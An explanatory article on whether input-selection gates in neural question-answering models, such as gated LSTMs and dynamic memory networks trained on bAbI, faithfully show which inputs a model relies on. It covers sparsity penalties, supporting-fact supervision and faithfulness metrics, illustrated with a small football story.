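# Do input-selection gates in neural question-answering models reveal the inputs the model relies on?

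## What is an input-selection gate, and what would it mean for a model to rely on an input?

Question answering is the task of answering a question about a given text. A neural network does this using long lists of numbers, which don't readily show which sentences an answer rests on. Some networks therefore contain an input-selection gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute for each word or sentence. The gate multiplies either the whole word or sentence or the change it makes to the network's memory, so the input passes through when the gate is open (near 1) and is mostly blocked when the gate is near 0. Anyone can print these numbers after the network answers, and researchers have taken the open gates as a record of the inputs it used. Whether they are right depends on how the gates work and on what it means for a network to use, or rely on, an input.

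### Recurrent networks and their gates

A recurrent network processes a text one piece at a time. It turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines it with a second vector, the hidden state, which carries whatever the network has kept of the text so far:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the old state and hₜ is the new one. The function f has the same learned weights at every step. In the simplest design, the network answers from the final state alone, so an early sentence can affect the answer only if all the later updates preserve some information from it.

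The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with extra machinery for keeping such traces. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe the version most common in the literature, which has a memory cell c and updates it like this:

cₜ = iₜ ⊙ zₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

The vector zₜ is the new content, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The input gate iₜ sets how much new content enters the memory, the forget gate fₜ sets how much old memory stays, and an output gate controls what the cell passes on. All three gates are vectors, with one entry for each dimension of the memory. If the memory has two dimensions and the input gate is (0.9, 0.1), the cell adds 90% of the new content's first entry but only 10% of its second, so neither number alone shows whether the word entered the memory.

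Raiman and Sidor (2015), in *Occam's Gates*, added such a number. Their gate comes before the ordinary LSTM gates and multiplies every entry of the input vector by the same amount:

gₜ = σ(p·xₜ + q·hₜ₋₁ + b), and then x′ₜ = gₜ·xₜ

The weights p, q and b are learned, and σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.1 shrinks the word's whole vector to a tenth of its size. The design assumes that each input, a word or a fact, is an inseparable unit, so if a word is superfluous, all of its dimensions are too. On that basis, Raiman and Sidor presented their gates as a human-readable picture of the inputs the network uses.

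The gate can also sit one step later. Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2016), in *Ask Me Anything*, built a network that goes over a story several times and computes one gate per sentence on each pass, from the sentence, the question and the memory left by the previous pass. The gate scales the update:

hₜ = gₜ·GRU(cₜ, hₜ₋₁) + (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁

A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and cₜ here is the vector for a sentence. If gₜ is 0, the sentence leaves the state unchanged. In Raiman and Sidor's design, a zero gate blanks out the word, but the LSTM still takes a step and may change its memory. In both designs, one number controls a whole word or sentence, which is why the gate looks like a decision about that word or sentence.

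Gates also differ in whether they can close completely. A sigmoid's output can get close to 0 but never reach it, so both of these designs have soft gates. A soft gate of 0.01 makes a word's vector a hundred times smaller, but larger weights later in the network could undo this. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, therefore treat any nonzero value as a leak of information. A hard gate is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and a value of 0 removes the input entirely.

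Training a network only to answer questions does little to close its gates, so researchers either add a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as gates open, or train the gates on labels that mark the relevant sentences. Gates differ from attention weights, which divide a fixed total of 1 among the positions in a text, because gates can all be open or all be nearly shut at the same time.

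### The bAbI tasks and a football story

In this line of work, such labels usually come from bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. The tasks are built from a small simulated world in which characters walk between places and pick up, drop or hand over objects. A simple grammar turns these events into English sentences. The simulation keeps track of where everything is, so it also supplies the correct answers. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six places and three objects. Each task has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and a model passes at 95% accuracy, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary.

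Each training question also comes with the statements needed to answer it, its supporting facts, which a learner may use or ignore. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015) reprints a story from the second task in which the line "Where is the football?" carries the label "garden 3 4". The answer is garden, and it follows from sentence 3, where Mary gets the football, and sentence 4, where she travels to the garden. A shorter story of the same type will serve as the running example:

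1. John picked up the football.
2. Mary went to the kitchen.
3. John went to the garden.

The question is "Where is the football?" and the answer is "garden". Sentences 1 and 3 are labeled as the supporting facts. Sentence 1 names no place and sentence 3 does not mention the football, so a reader has to combine them to infer that the football is in the garden because John has it and he is there. Sentence 2 is irrelevant. Gates that matched the labels would be open for sentences 1 and 3 and closed for sentence 2.

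Real stories in this task are longer, with an average of 15.5 sentences and two supporting facts according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), so a gate has more sentences to exclude. Kumar and colleagues show the gate values for one such story. On the first pass, the gate opened on the sentence in which John puts down the football. On a later pass, it opened on the sentence that gives John's location, but it also gave some weight to a sentence about another place he had been earlier.

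The tasks are old and small, but researchers still use them. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) reports that a memory-equipped language model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 39.5% on the second task after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding supporting-fact labels to only 1% of the training samples raised the score to about 74%.

### Reliance

A model relies on an input if changing or removing that input would change how the model reaches its answer. We can test this by intervening on the football story. If replacing "garden" with "office" in sentence 3 changes the model's answer to "office", the model relies on sentence 3. Replacing "kitchen" with "bathroom" in sentence 2 should not affect how a model that follows John and the ball reaches its answer.

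Reliance concerns how a model reaches its answer, and a model can use an input even if removing it would not change the answer. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a row of digits contained more 8s than 1s, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then searched for the fewest digits that would preserve its answer. The search always left a single digit, since a row with one 8 does contain more 8s than 1s. Yet the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so consistently. De Cao and colleagues call it hindsight bias to conclude wrongly that the network did not use a digit because the digit turned out to be dispensable. So although a changed answer is good evidence that a model relies on the removed input, an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it does not.

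Agreement between an answer and a displayed selection is even weaker evidence of reliance. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes this point about language models that write out an intermediate result before deciding. The decision may follow logically from the intermediate result even though the model reached it from the original input by another route. The paper tests for this by altering the intermediate result and checking whether the decision changes. Likewise, a sentence that a gate lets through may fit the answer perfectly but have contributed nothing to it.

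### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided, but they would still help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers.

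It follows, in their view, that human judgements and human-made labels should not be used to test faithfulness, partly because an explanation has to cover wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model answers "kitchen" to the football question because it relied on sentence 2. A faithful explanation would point to sentence 2, but it would score poorly when compared with the supporting facts. The labels describe what the question requires, so they are the same for every model, including one that guesses.

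Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to models with a built-in explanation, such as a gate, because they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) are less strict about hard selection. Their benchmark, *ERASER*, is for models that select part of the text as the basis of their answer (a rationale). If one component extracts some sentences and another answers from those sentences alone, they count the selection as faithful by construction. That argument does not apply to soft gates, which leave all of the text available to some degree. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to be practically unattainable, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than look for a single counterexample.

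### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two measurements have become standard for this purpose. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it has the whole text x, and let r be the selected part. DeYoung and colleagues define:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the selection, so a low score is good, even though the name suggests the opposite. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the selection is removed, so a high score is good. Suppose a model gives "garden" a probability of 0.95 on the full story, 0.93 on the selected sentences 1 and 3 alone, and 0.10 on sentence 2 alone. Sufficiency is then 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.85, which are both good scores.

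Soft gates do not divide the text cleanly into selected and unselected parts, so they need the extra step of choosing one or more cut-offs, and the results depend partly on that choice. For soft scores on words, DeYoung and colleagues either keep the highest-scoring words, up to the average length of a human rationale, or average the results over several cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50%.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also points out that cutting text may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on fifteen-sentence stories may behave oddly on a two-sentence story, in which case the score reflects both the importance of the missing sentences and the unfamiliarity of the shortened story. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions,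 for which training must have prepared the model.

The two scores can also disagree. If a story said twice that the football was in the garden, either sentence alone would be enough for the answer, but deleting one would change nothing because the other would remain. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone who applies a test has to justify the choices made in it by the explanation's intended use.

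### A right selection and a wrong route

Even when both scores are excellent, the model may not have used everything in the selection. For example, a network might have soft gates that are open on sentences 1 and 3 and nearly shut on 2. The rest of the network could still have learned to name the last place mentioned in the story regardless of the gate values, as long as no gate reaches zero. It would then answer "garden". The table compares this network with one that follows the ball.

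| Text given to the model | Following the ball | Naming the last place |
|---|---|---|
| Full story | garden | garden |
| Sentences 1 and 3 only | garden | garden |
| Sentence 2 only | no basis for an answer | kitchen |
| Sentence 1 becomes "Mary picked up the football" | kitchen | garden |
| "Mary went to the office" added at the end | garden | office |

The second and third rows are the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the shortcut passes both. If the network always gives its answer a probability of 1, it gets the best possible scores, 0 and 1. The tests don't detect that sentence 1 has no effect on the answer, because they keep or delete sentences 1 and 3 together, and sentence 3 alone accounts for both results. Only a change to sentence 1 alone, or a new last place, exposes the difference. Rewriting sentence 1 is a better check than deleting it, since a network without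 the information needed to locate the ball must still name some place and might name "garden" by chance.

bAbI allows similar shortcuts. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on the second task with the questions shuffled at random, while each story kept its original answer. The network could no longer tell which object the question was about, but it still scored 86%, compared with 100% with the true questions and 17% with the questions but no usable story. This shows that high accuracy on the task is possible with very little tracking of the football, though it doesn't identify the pattern the network found or prove that a network with the true questions would use the same one. The last-place rule also works on part of a story benchmark analysed in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), where naming the most recently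 mentioned container gave the right answer 72% of the time on the 42% of the data where the rule applied.

There are three separate questions about a model with gates: whether it answers accurately when it selects its inputs, whether the gates open on the supporting facts, and whether the model used what the gates selected. An answer to one does not settle the others. DeYoung and colleagues tested a hard-selection model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.917 out of 1 when its training included human-marked words and 0.903 when it did not. The overlap between its selection and the human-marked words was 0.692 with that training and 0.379 without it, so a large difference in agreement came with only a small difference in accuracy. The network that names the last place gets the football question right and its gates open on exactly the labelled sentences, but it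 never uses sentence 1.

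## How does a sparsity penalty make a recurrent network choose its inputs?

A network can answer well with all its gates open, as long as its later weights ignore the irrelevant sentences. Raiman and Sidor therefore added the gate values to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An open gate then raises the loss unless its input improves the answers enough to compensate. They expected a network that used fewer inputs to do better on new examples.

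### Two forms of the gate

The simpler form is the linear gate from the previous section, g = σ(p·x + q·h + b). If the input's score p·x is 2, the state's score q·h is −0.5 and b is −0.3, the sum is 1.2 and the gate is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77. The gated input x′ = 0.77x then replaces x everywhere in the LSTM step, including the formulas for the LSTM's own three gates.

Because the linear gate only adds its terms, the state cannot change which of two inputs scores higher. Suppose the state carries the question, and that "Mary went to the kitchen" scores 1 while "John went to the garden" scores 2. A different question may raise or lower both scores, but it does so by the same amount, so John's sentence gets the higher gate even when the question is about Mary. (This ignores the way the state changes from one sentence to the next.) The second-order gate of Raiman and Sidor removes the restriction with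 a term that multiplies the state by the input:

g = σ(hᵀWx + p·x + q·h + b)

The matrix W has one learned weight for every pair of a state entry and an input entry, so a sentence about Mary can score high when the question is about Mary and low when it is about John. All the gates in the question-answering model have this form.

Some later evidence suggests that such products matter. *Focused Hierarchical RNNs for Conditional Sequence Processing* (Ke, Żołna and colleagues, 2018) describes a question-answering network with one gate per word. Each gate receives the entry-by-entry product of the question vector and the text vector. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries, removing this product lowered the network's BLEU-1 score from 27.3 to 18.5. BLEU-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

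### One number per word

A gate can also have a separate value for each entry of the word's vector. In *EleAtt-RNN*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019) compute such a gate, again from the current input and the previous state, and multiply the input by it entry by entry. They mainly wanted to recognise human actions more accurately, and the separate values helped.

As with the LSTM's own input gate, though, no single value shows whether the word got through. A penalty on such a gate also doesn't necessarily make the network select words. With 50 values per word, the network could reduce the penalty by closing the same 40 for every word. Most of the gate values would then be closed, but the network would still get some information from every word.

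With a single gate per word, the network can reduce the penalty only by scaling down whole words. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, similarly give each group of weights one gate, so that the group is kept or removed as a whole, which reduces computation. A single gate per word cannot pass part of a word's meaning and block the rest. Raiman and Sidor accept this limitation when they assume that each input is an inseparable unit.

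### Gating words, then facts

For stories, Raiman and Sidor stacked two gated LSTMs to form a Hierarchical Gated LSTM. The lower LSTM reads the words of a single fact, with a gate on each word. Its final state, a vector of 30 numbers, represents the whole fact and becomes one input to the upper LSTM, which has a gate on each fact.

On the football story, a separate gated LSTM first reads the question, "Where is the football?", and passes its final state to the upper LSTM. The lower LSTM then reads "John picked up the football" word by word and produces a fact vector. The upper LSTM computes a gate from that vector, its own previous state and the average of the question's word vectors, multiplies the fact vector by the gate and updates its state. The two LSTMs repeat these steps for the other two sentences. A decoder LSTM then turns the upper LSTM's last state into the answer, one word at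 a time.

The upper part is a stack of six LSTMs with 20 numbers each. The gate sits at the bottom of the stack but reads the top layer's state from the previous step, so it can use the most processed version of the story so far.

The model reads the question first, so the fact gates can depend on it. The word gates in this design can't use the question, because the lower LSTM receives only the fact. They can learn that place names are generally useful, but not that a particular question is about John's location rather than Mary's.

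The network also reads the story only once, which limits how selective even the fact gates can be. Suppose the story begins "John went to the garden. John picked up the football." When the network computes the first gate, nothing yet connects John with the football, so it has to let through John's movement, and everyone else's, in case they matter later. A gate can therefore be open on a sentence that turns out to be irrelevant. The network of Kumar and colleagues avoids this problem by reading the story several times.

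### What the penalty trades off

The new objective is:

J* = J + λ·Σg

J is the original loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. Σg is the sum of all the gates, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Raiman and Sidor chose λ by trying several values. The term λΣg is an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute values. Here that sum equals Σg because the gates are sigmoid outputs, which are never negative. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, describes earlier networks with the same penalty on sigmoid units, but reports few papers that used it.

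Suppose the three fact gates in the football story are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and λ is 0.1. The gates sum to 1.9, so the penalty is 0.19. This is an illustration; in the bAbI experiments, Raiman and Sidor penalised the word gates this way but trained the fact gates on the supporting-fact labels. Let J be −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives "garden". The table uses assumed values of p to show what happens when one gate closes further.

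| Gates on sentences 1, 2 and 3 | p | J | Penalty | J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 1.04 |

Closing the gate on Mary's sentence lowers the total slightly, because the penalty falls and the answer does not get worse. Closing the gate on John's move reduces the penalty by 0.07 but raises J by 0.87. Gradient descent, which trains the network by small steps that reduce the loss, pushes the gate on Mary's sentence down and keeps the gate on John's move up. A gate settles where lowering it a little further would raise J by exactly as much as it would reduce the penalty.

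A gate's value thus depends on λ as well as on the sentence. Closing a fully open gate lowers the penalty by 0.1 here, so if losing a helpful sentence would raise J by only 0.05, closing its gate lowers the total. If λ were 0.01, closing the gate would raise the total. A gate can also close on a relevant sentence because another sentence repeats its information. If two sentences both place the football in the garden, the network can close one gate without making the answer worse. Raiman and Sidor describe their goal as a minimal set of useful inputs, which may leave out some useful ones.

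Gradient descent adjusts the three gates in the table together, because the same weights produce all gates at the same level. A step that closes the gate on Mary's sentence therefore changes the gates in every other story too. Training produces a general rule about which inputs tend to be worth the penalty, and the rule may be wrong about a particular new story.

### Why the gate shrinks but never closes

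When an L1 penalty acts directly on a number, it pulls with the same force however small the number gets, and can bring it to exactly 0. A sigmoid gate behaves differently because training does not change the gate directly. It changes the score inside the sigmoid, which we can call a. A small change in a changes the gate by g(1 − g) times as much, so the slope of the loss with respect to a is:

(∂J/∂g + λ)·g(1 − g)

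The first term in the bracket is the effect of the gate on the answer. For an irrelevant sentence it is 0, which leaves a downward pull of λ·g(1 − g). With λ at 0.1, this pull fades as the gate closes:

| Gate g | Score a | Pull on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.0001 |

Each further tenfold reduction in the gate's value requires the score to fall by about another 2.3, while the force pushing the score down becomes about ten times weaker. A gate of exactly 0 would need a score of minus infinity, so the network can make an irrelevant sentence's contribution very small but cannot remove it. Louizos and colleagues get exact zeros by using a different function, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

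The penalty also lowers the gates on useful inputs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the internal activity of a language model as a small number of active features. The L1 penalty pushes every feature down and the main loss pushes the needed ones up, so the needed features settle at values that are systematically too low. A fact gate of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the network needed 80% of the sentence, and larger weights later in the network can make up for the reduction. Louizos and colleagues contrast this with a penalty on the number of nonzero values, which is the same for a gate of 0.1 as for a gate of 1 and so does not shrink the open gates.

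The L1 penalty pushes gates towards 0 but not towards 1. Intermediate values are therefore hard to interpret, because a gate of 0.5 could be a useful sentence's gate that the penalty has shrunk or an irrelevant sentence's gate that has not fully closed. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* trains an LSTM's ordinary gates towards both 0 and 1, and reports no loss of performance.

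### Raising the penalty gradually

Raiman and Sidor warn that forcing sparsity too soon can do more harm than good, because the network can easily reduce the loss by shutting every gate. In the football story, the untrained network cannot use the text, so with six places to choose from it gives "garden" a probability of about 1/6, and J is about 1.79 whether the gates are open or shut. If the three gates start at 0.5, closing them removes a penalty of 0.15 without raising J. Opening them would lower J only after the rest of the network had learned to track the football, which is hard to do once the gates are nearly shut. A gate of 0.01 makes the input 100 times smaller, which also shrinks the training signal for the weights applied to that input. The gate's own score also barely changes, as the table above shows.

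If λ is too large, even a trained network gets the lowest total loss by closing every gate. At λ = 2, gates of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two supporting facts add a penalty of 3.4, which is more than the loss of 1.79 from guessing.

To let the network explore first, Raiman and Sidor raise λ during training. They compare three schedules, where e counts the passes made so far over the training data (epochs) and T is the epoch at which λ reaches its maximum:

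- flat: λ = λmax throughout
- linear: λ = (e/T)·λmax until epoch T, then λmax
- quadratic: λ = (e/T)²·λmax until epoch T, then λmax

With λmax = 0.1 and T = 10, λ at epoch 2 is 0.1 on the flat schedule, 0.02 on the linear one and 0.004 on the quadratic one. At epoch 5, λ is 0.05 on the linear schedule and 0.025 on the quadratic one. The quadratic schedule puts almost no penalty on the gates at first and increases it faster near the end.

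Researchers who train sparse autoencoders face a similar problem and often use the same remedy. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that a feature can stay at exactly 0 permanently because it receives no training signal there. A sigmoid gate always receives some signal, so it can recover, but slowly. *Training SAEs*, part of the documentation for the SAELens software library, recommends raising the L1 penalty slowly to avoid such dead features. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, raise the weight of their non-L1 sparsity penalty linearly from 0 over the whole of training, though they say they have not tested all their choices separately.

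A strict penalty from the start can work better than one that tightens gradually. Ke and colleagues trained their network to find the most frequent digit among the first k digits of a sequence. In some versions, the gates could open almost freely until the network reached a target accuracy, and then the penalty tightened. In another, the penalty was strict from the start. On sequences of 200 digits, the strict version scored 99.4%, and the best gradual version scored 93.6%.

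This may be because Ke and colleagues' penalty, unlike Raiman and Sidor's, is zero until the sum of the gates exceeds a set share of the sequence length, 10% in the strict version. If the threshold were two open gates in the football story, gates that sum to 1.9 would incur no penalty, so closing them all would not reduce it. The threshold therefore removes the incentive to close every gate, which was the reason for starting with a weak penalty. But Ke and colleagues also used gates that are either open or closed, and a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

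### Sentiment, paraphrases and characters

Raiman and Sidor first tested the penalty on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. People labelled the sentences and their parts, over 215,000 phrases, on a five-step scale from terrible to terrific. A single gated LSTM reads a phrase word by word, and a classifier predicts the label from its final state. Ideally, the gates would open only on emotionally loaded words. Raiman and Sidor trained models with hidden states of 25, 50 and 150 numbers at different values of λ, and report that the penalty improved results by 5%. The gain was clearest in the larger models, as expected if the penalty reduces overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning a general pattern).

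The linear schedule improved on the flat one by 1%, which could easily be noise. *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2015) reports an average of 46.4% for an ordinary LSTM on the same five classes, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

The second test was paraphrase detection on 9,927 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Each sentence goes through its own gated LSTM. The network estimates similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two final states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the human rating, plus λ times the sum of the gates in both sentences. The penalty improved recall, the share of true paraphrases that the model finds, by 18%, and the linear schedule improved it by 7% over the flat one. These effects are larger, but recall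 is not reduced by false positives, so a model that labels every pair a paraphrase has perfect recall.

The gains support the claim that the penalty helps a network generalise. They are weaker evidence about which words the gates select, because a penalty can reduce overfitting just by weakening the input. Connecting accuracy with selection would require comparing the learned gates with gates that are equally closed overall but open on random words.

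One paraphrase model reads single characters instead of words and was not given the word boundaries. In one pair of sentences, its gates still followed those boundaries. In another pair, which includes a "Hmm" drawn out over many letters, they favoured capital letters and skipped the repeated ones. Raiman and Sidor conclude that the model uses word boundaries and can ignore superfluous characters.

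### The evidence for reading the gates

Raiman and Sidor claim that their gates let people judge which pieces of information are relevant to a problem and see which inputs the network used. In the master's thesis *Building blocks for the mind*, Raiman (2017) goes further and claims that enforced sparsity "reveals the machine's behavior" and justifies its output to the user.

The penalty gives some reason to believe that the model relies on the inputs whose gates are open. Every open gate adds to the training loss, so gates that stay open across thousands of training examples have probably improved the answers enough to offset the penalty. But this argument is about the gating rule as a whole, and a rule that lowers the loss on average can still open a gate on a sentence that contributes nothing to a particular answer.

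The paper's only evidence about individual answers is pictures. They show the two pairs of sentences from the character model and one bAbI story at three stages of training, where the gates match the relevant facts more closely as accuracy rises. Raiman and Sidor treat the match between the highlighted text and what a reader would consider relevant as a sign that the gates are informative. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this match makes the gates plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful. One of the thesis's two main experiments has the same problem. In it, a recommender system trained for sparsity agreed with human decisions more often than earlier systems did, which shows that its recommendations were good but doesn't show that the selected elements produced them.

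A simple experiment could test whether the character model really ignores the repeated letters in "Hmm". If it does, deleting a few of them should barely change its similarity score, while removing a space or a capital letter should change it more. Raiman and Sidor report no such experiment.

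## How are gates trained on labelled supporting facts?

With a sparsity penalty, the network has to learn on its own which sentences it can leave out. The supporting-fact labels in bAbI allow a more direct method, training each gate towards 1 on the labelled sentences and towards 0 on the others. The network gets the labels only during training, so it must compute the gates for a test story from the text and the question. Weston and colleagues call training with supporting-fact labels strong supervision, as opposed to weak supervision, where a model learns from questions and answers alone.

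### Memory networks

An earlier design, the memory network, learned from the same kind of labels without gates. It stores each story sentence as a separate vector, scores how well each one matches the question, and picks the best. It then scores the sentences against both the question and the first pick, takes a second sentence, and ranks the possible answer words given the two. On the football story, it should pick sentence 1 because of the football and then sentence 3 because of John. According to *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017), the training data supply both correct picks, and the model learns from them through a margin ranking loss. This loss pushes the labelled sentence's score above the others by a set amount.

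This model needed labels because it picks the sentence with the highest score. A small change in the weights usually leaves the pick unchanged, so gradient descent cannot use the error in the answer to work out how to adjust the scores. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) describes a version that replaces the labels with a hand-written rule. The first pick must share a word with the question, and the second must share one word with the first pick and another with the answer. In the football story, if the rule ignores words like "the", it picks sentence 1 because it shares "football" with the question, then sentence 3 because it shares "John" with sentence 1 and "garden" with the answer.

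A soft gate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train it on labels, on answers or on both.

### The fact loss of the gated LSTM

Raiman and Sidor used the labels for the fact gates of their two-level LSTM. With S as the set of supporting facts, the loss is:

E_fact = −Σ ln gᵢ (over facts in S) − μ·Σ ln(1 − gᵢ) (over facts not in S)

This is a cross-entropy, which is 0 when every gate equals its label and grows without limit as a gate approaches the wrong extreme. The weight μ sets how much the unsupporting facts count. For gates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on the football story and μ = 0.5, the loss is:

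−ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 − 0.5·ln(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.44

A gate of 0.1 on a supporting fact would contribute 2.30 to the loss, while a gate of 0.9 on Mary's sentence would contribute only 1.15. Raiman and Sidor introduced μ because they thought one kind of mistake was more harmful. They mention false negatives twice in the sentence explaining this, but they presumably meant that missing a supporting fact is worse than admitting an irrelevant one. A μ below 1 also helps keep irrelevant sentences from dominating the loss when they are in the majority, as in a story with 13 irrelevant sentences and two supporting ones.

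The paper's formula lacks both minus signs. Minimising it as printed would close the gates on the supporting facts and open the others. The text describes a cross-entropy with targets of 1 for supporting facts and 0 for the rest, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

The paper is also unclear about what F means. In the fact loss, F has to mean the supporting facts, but the text defines it as the set of all facts. The penalty on the word gates is also summed over F. If F means only the supporting facts there, no penalty pushes down the gates on the words of a non-supporting fact such as "Mary went to the kitchen". The text refers to all the word gates, which suggests that the penalty covers every word.

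The full objective is the sum of the answer error, λ_fact·E_fact, and λ_word times the word penalty. For the answer error, Raiman and Sidor use a margin loss, which requires the correct word to outscore every other word by a set amount. They found that it trained much faster than cross-entropy and gave similar results.

### How labels pull on a gate

Labels and a sparsity penalty affect a gate quite differently. The table gives the size of the gradient each produces on the gate's score before the sigmoid, with λ = 0.1 for a sparsity penalty on the fact gates, and μ = 0.5 and λ_fact = 1 for the labels.

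| Gate | Sparsity penalty (down) | Label on an unsupporting fact (down) | Label on a supporting fact (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The label pushes a gate down hardest when it is open on a sentence that isn't a supporting fact, whereas the penalty hardly moves a gate that is wide open. The label also pushes up the gates on supporting facts, so they don't settle at the reduced values that a penalty produces.

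A labelled gate can still take a middle value when the network can't tell whether a sentence will matter. Suppose a story opens with "John went to the garden", and a quarter of such opening sentences turn out to be supporting facts. If p is that proportion, the gate value with the lowest average fact loss is:

g = p / (p + μ(1 − p))

With p = 0.25, the gate value is 0.25 if μ = 1 and 0.4 if μ = 0.5. A gate of 0.4 would then reflect the chance that the sentence carries a label, raised somewhat by the choice of μ, and would not measure how much of the sentence the rest of the network uses. Under a sparsity penalty, an open gate has to improve the answers enough to outweigh the penalty, but a gate trained on labels can open just because it matches the label.

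### How the dynamic memory network scores a sentence

In Kumar and colleagues' dynamic memory network, one GRU reads all the words of the story in order, and its state at the end of each sentence becomes that sentence's vector c. This vector can therefore carry information from earlier sentences too. Another GRU turns the question into a vector q. The memory m starts equal to q and changes after each pass over the story.

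To compute a gate, the network first builds a long list of features:

[c, m, q, c∘q, c∘m, |c − q|, |c − m|, cᵀWq, cᵀWm]

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, like ⊙ above. The products are large and the absolute differences are small where the sentence matches the question or the memory. The last two features are single numbers that compare whole vectors using learned weights, much like the product term in Raiman and Sidor's second-order gate.

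A toy example shows why the network compares each sentence with the memory as well as the question. In this example, each vector has two entries, one for the football and one for John, though the entries of real vectors have no such simple meanings. The question is (1, 0), sentence 1 is (1, 1) and sentence 3 is (0, 1). The product of sentence 3 and the question is (0, 0), so they do not match. After the memory takes in sentence 1, it becomes (1, 1). Its product with sentence 3 is then (0, 1), so they match in the entry for John.

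A small two-layer network then turns the features z into a gate:

g = σ(W₂·tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

The inner layer lets the gate depend on combinations of features. On a later pass, for example, the gate can open for a sentence that matches the memory but not the question. Sentence 3 meets this condition, but sentence 1 does not.

### Two passes over the football story

The gate values below are an illustration of what the network should learn to do.

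| Sentence | Gate on pass 1 | Gate on pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. John picked up the football. | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2. Mary went to the kitchen. | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3. John went to the garden. | 0.05 | 0.95 |

On the first pass, the memory is just the question, so the gate opens on the sentence about the football. The network updates its state by the rule given earlier, hₜ = gₜ·GRU(cₜ, hₜ₋₁) + (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁. At sentence 1, 95% of the new state comes from the GRU. The network keeps 98% of its previous state at sentence 2 and 95% at sentence 3. The final state, which Kumar and colleagues call an episode, mostly reflects that John has the football. Another GRU combines the episode with the old memory to produce the new memory.

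On the second pass, the memory contains John, so the gate opens on the sentence about his move to the garden. The resulting episode updates the memory again, and an answer GRU initialized with that memory produces "garden".

Kumar and colleagues also add a special vector after the last sentence, and the network stops making passes when the gate selects it. For datasets without labels, they set a maximum number of passes instead.

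### Training the gates before the answers

The training loss has two parts:

J = α·E(gates) + β·E(answers)

The gate loss, weighted by α, and the answer loss, weighted by β, are both cross-entropies. Training starts with α = 1 and β = 0, so at first the network learns only to match the supporting-fact labels. Kumar and colleagues later set β to 1 and keep α at 1, so the network also learns from its wrong answers. By then, the gates should already be selecting sensible sentences.

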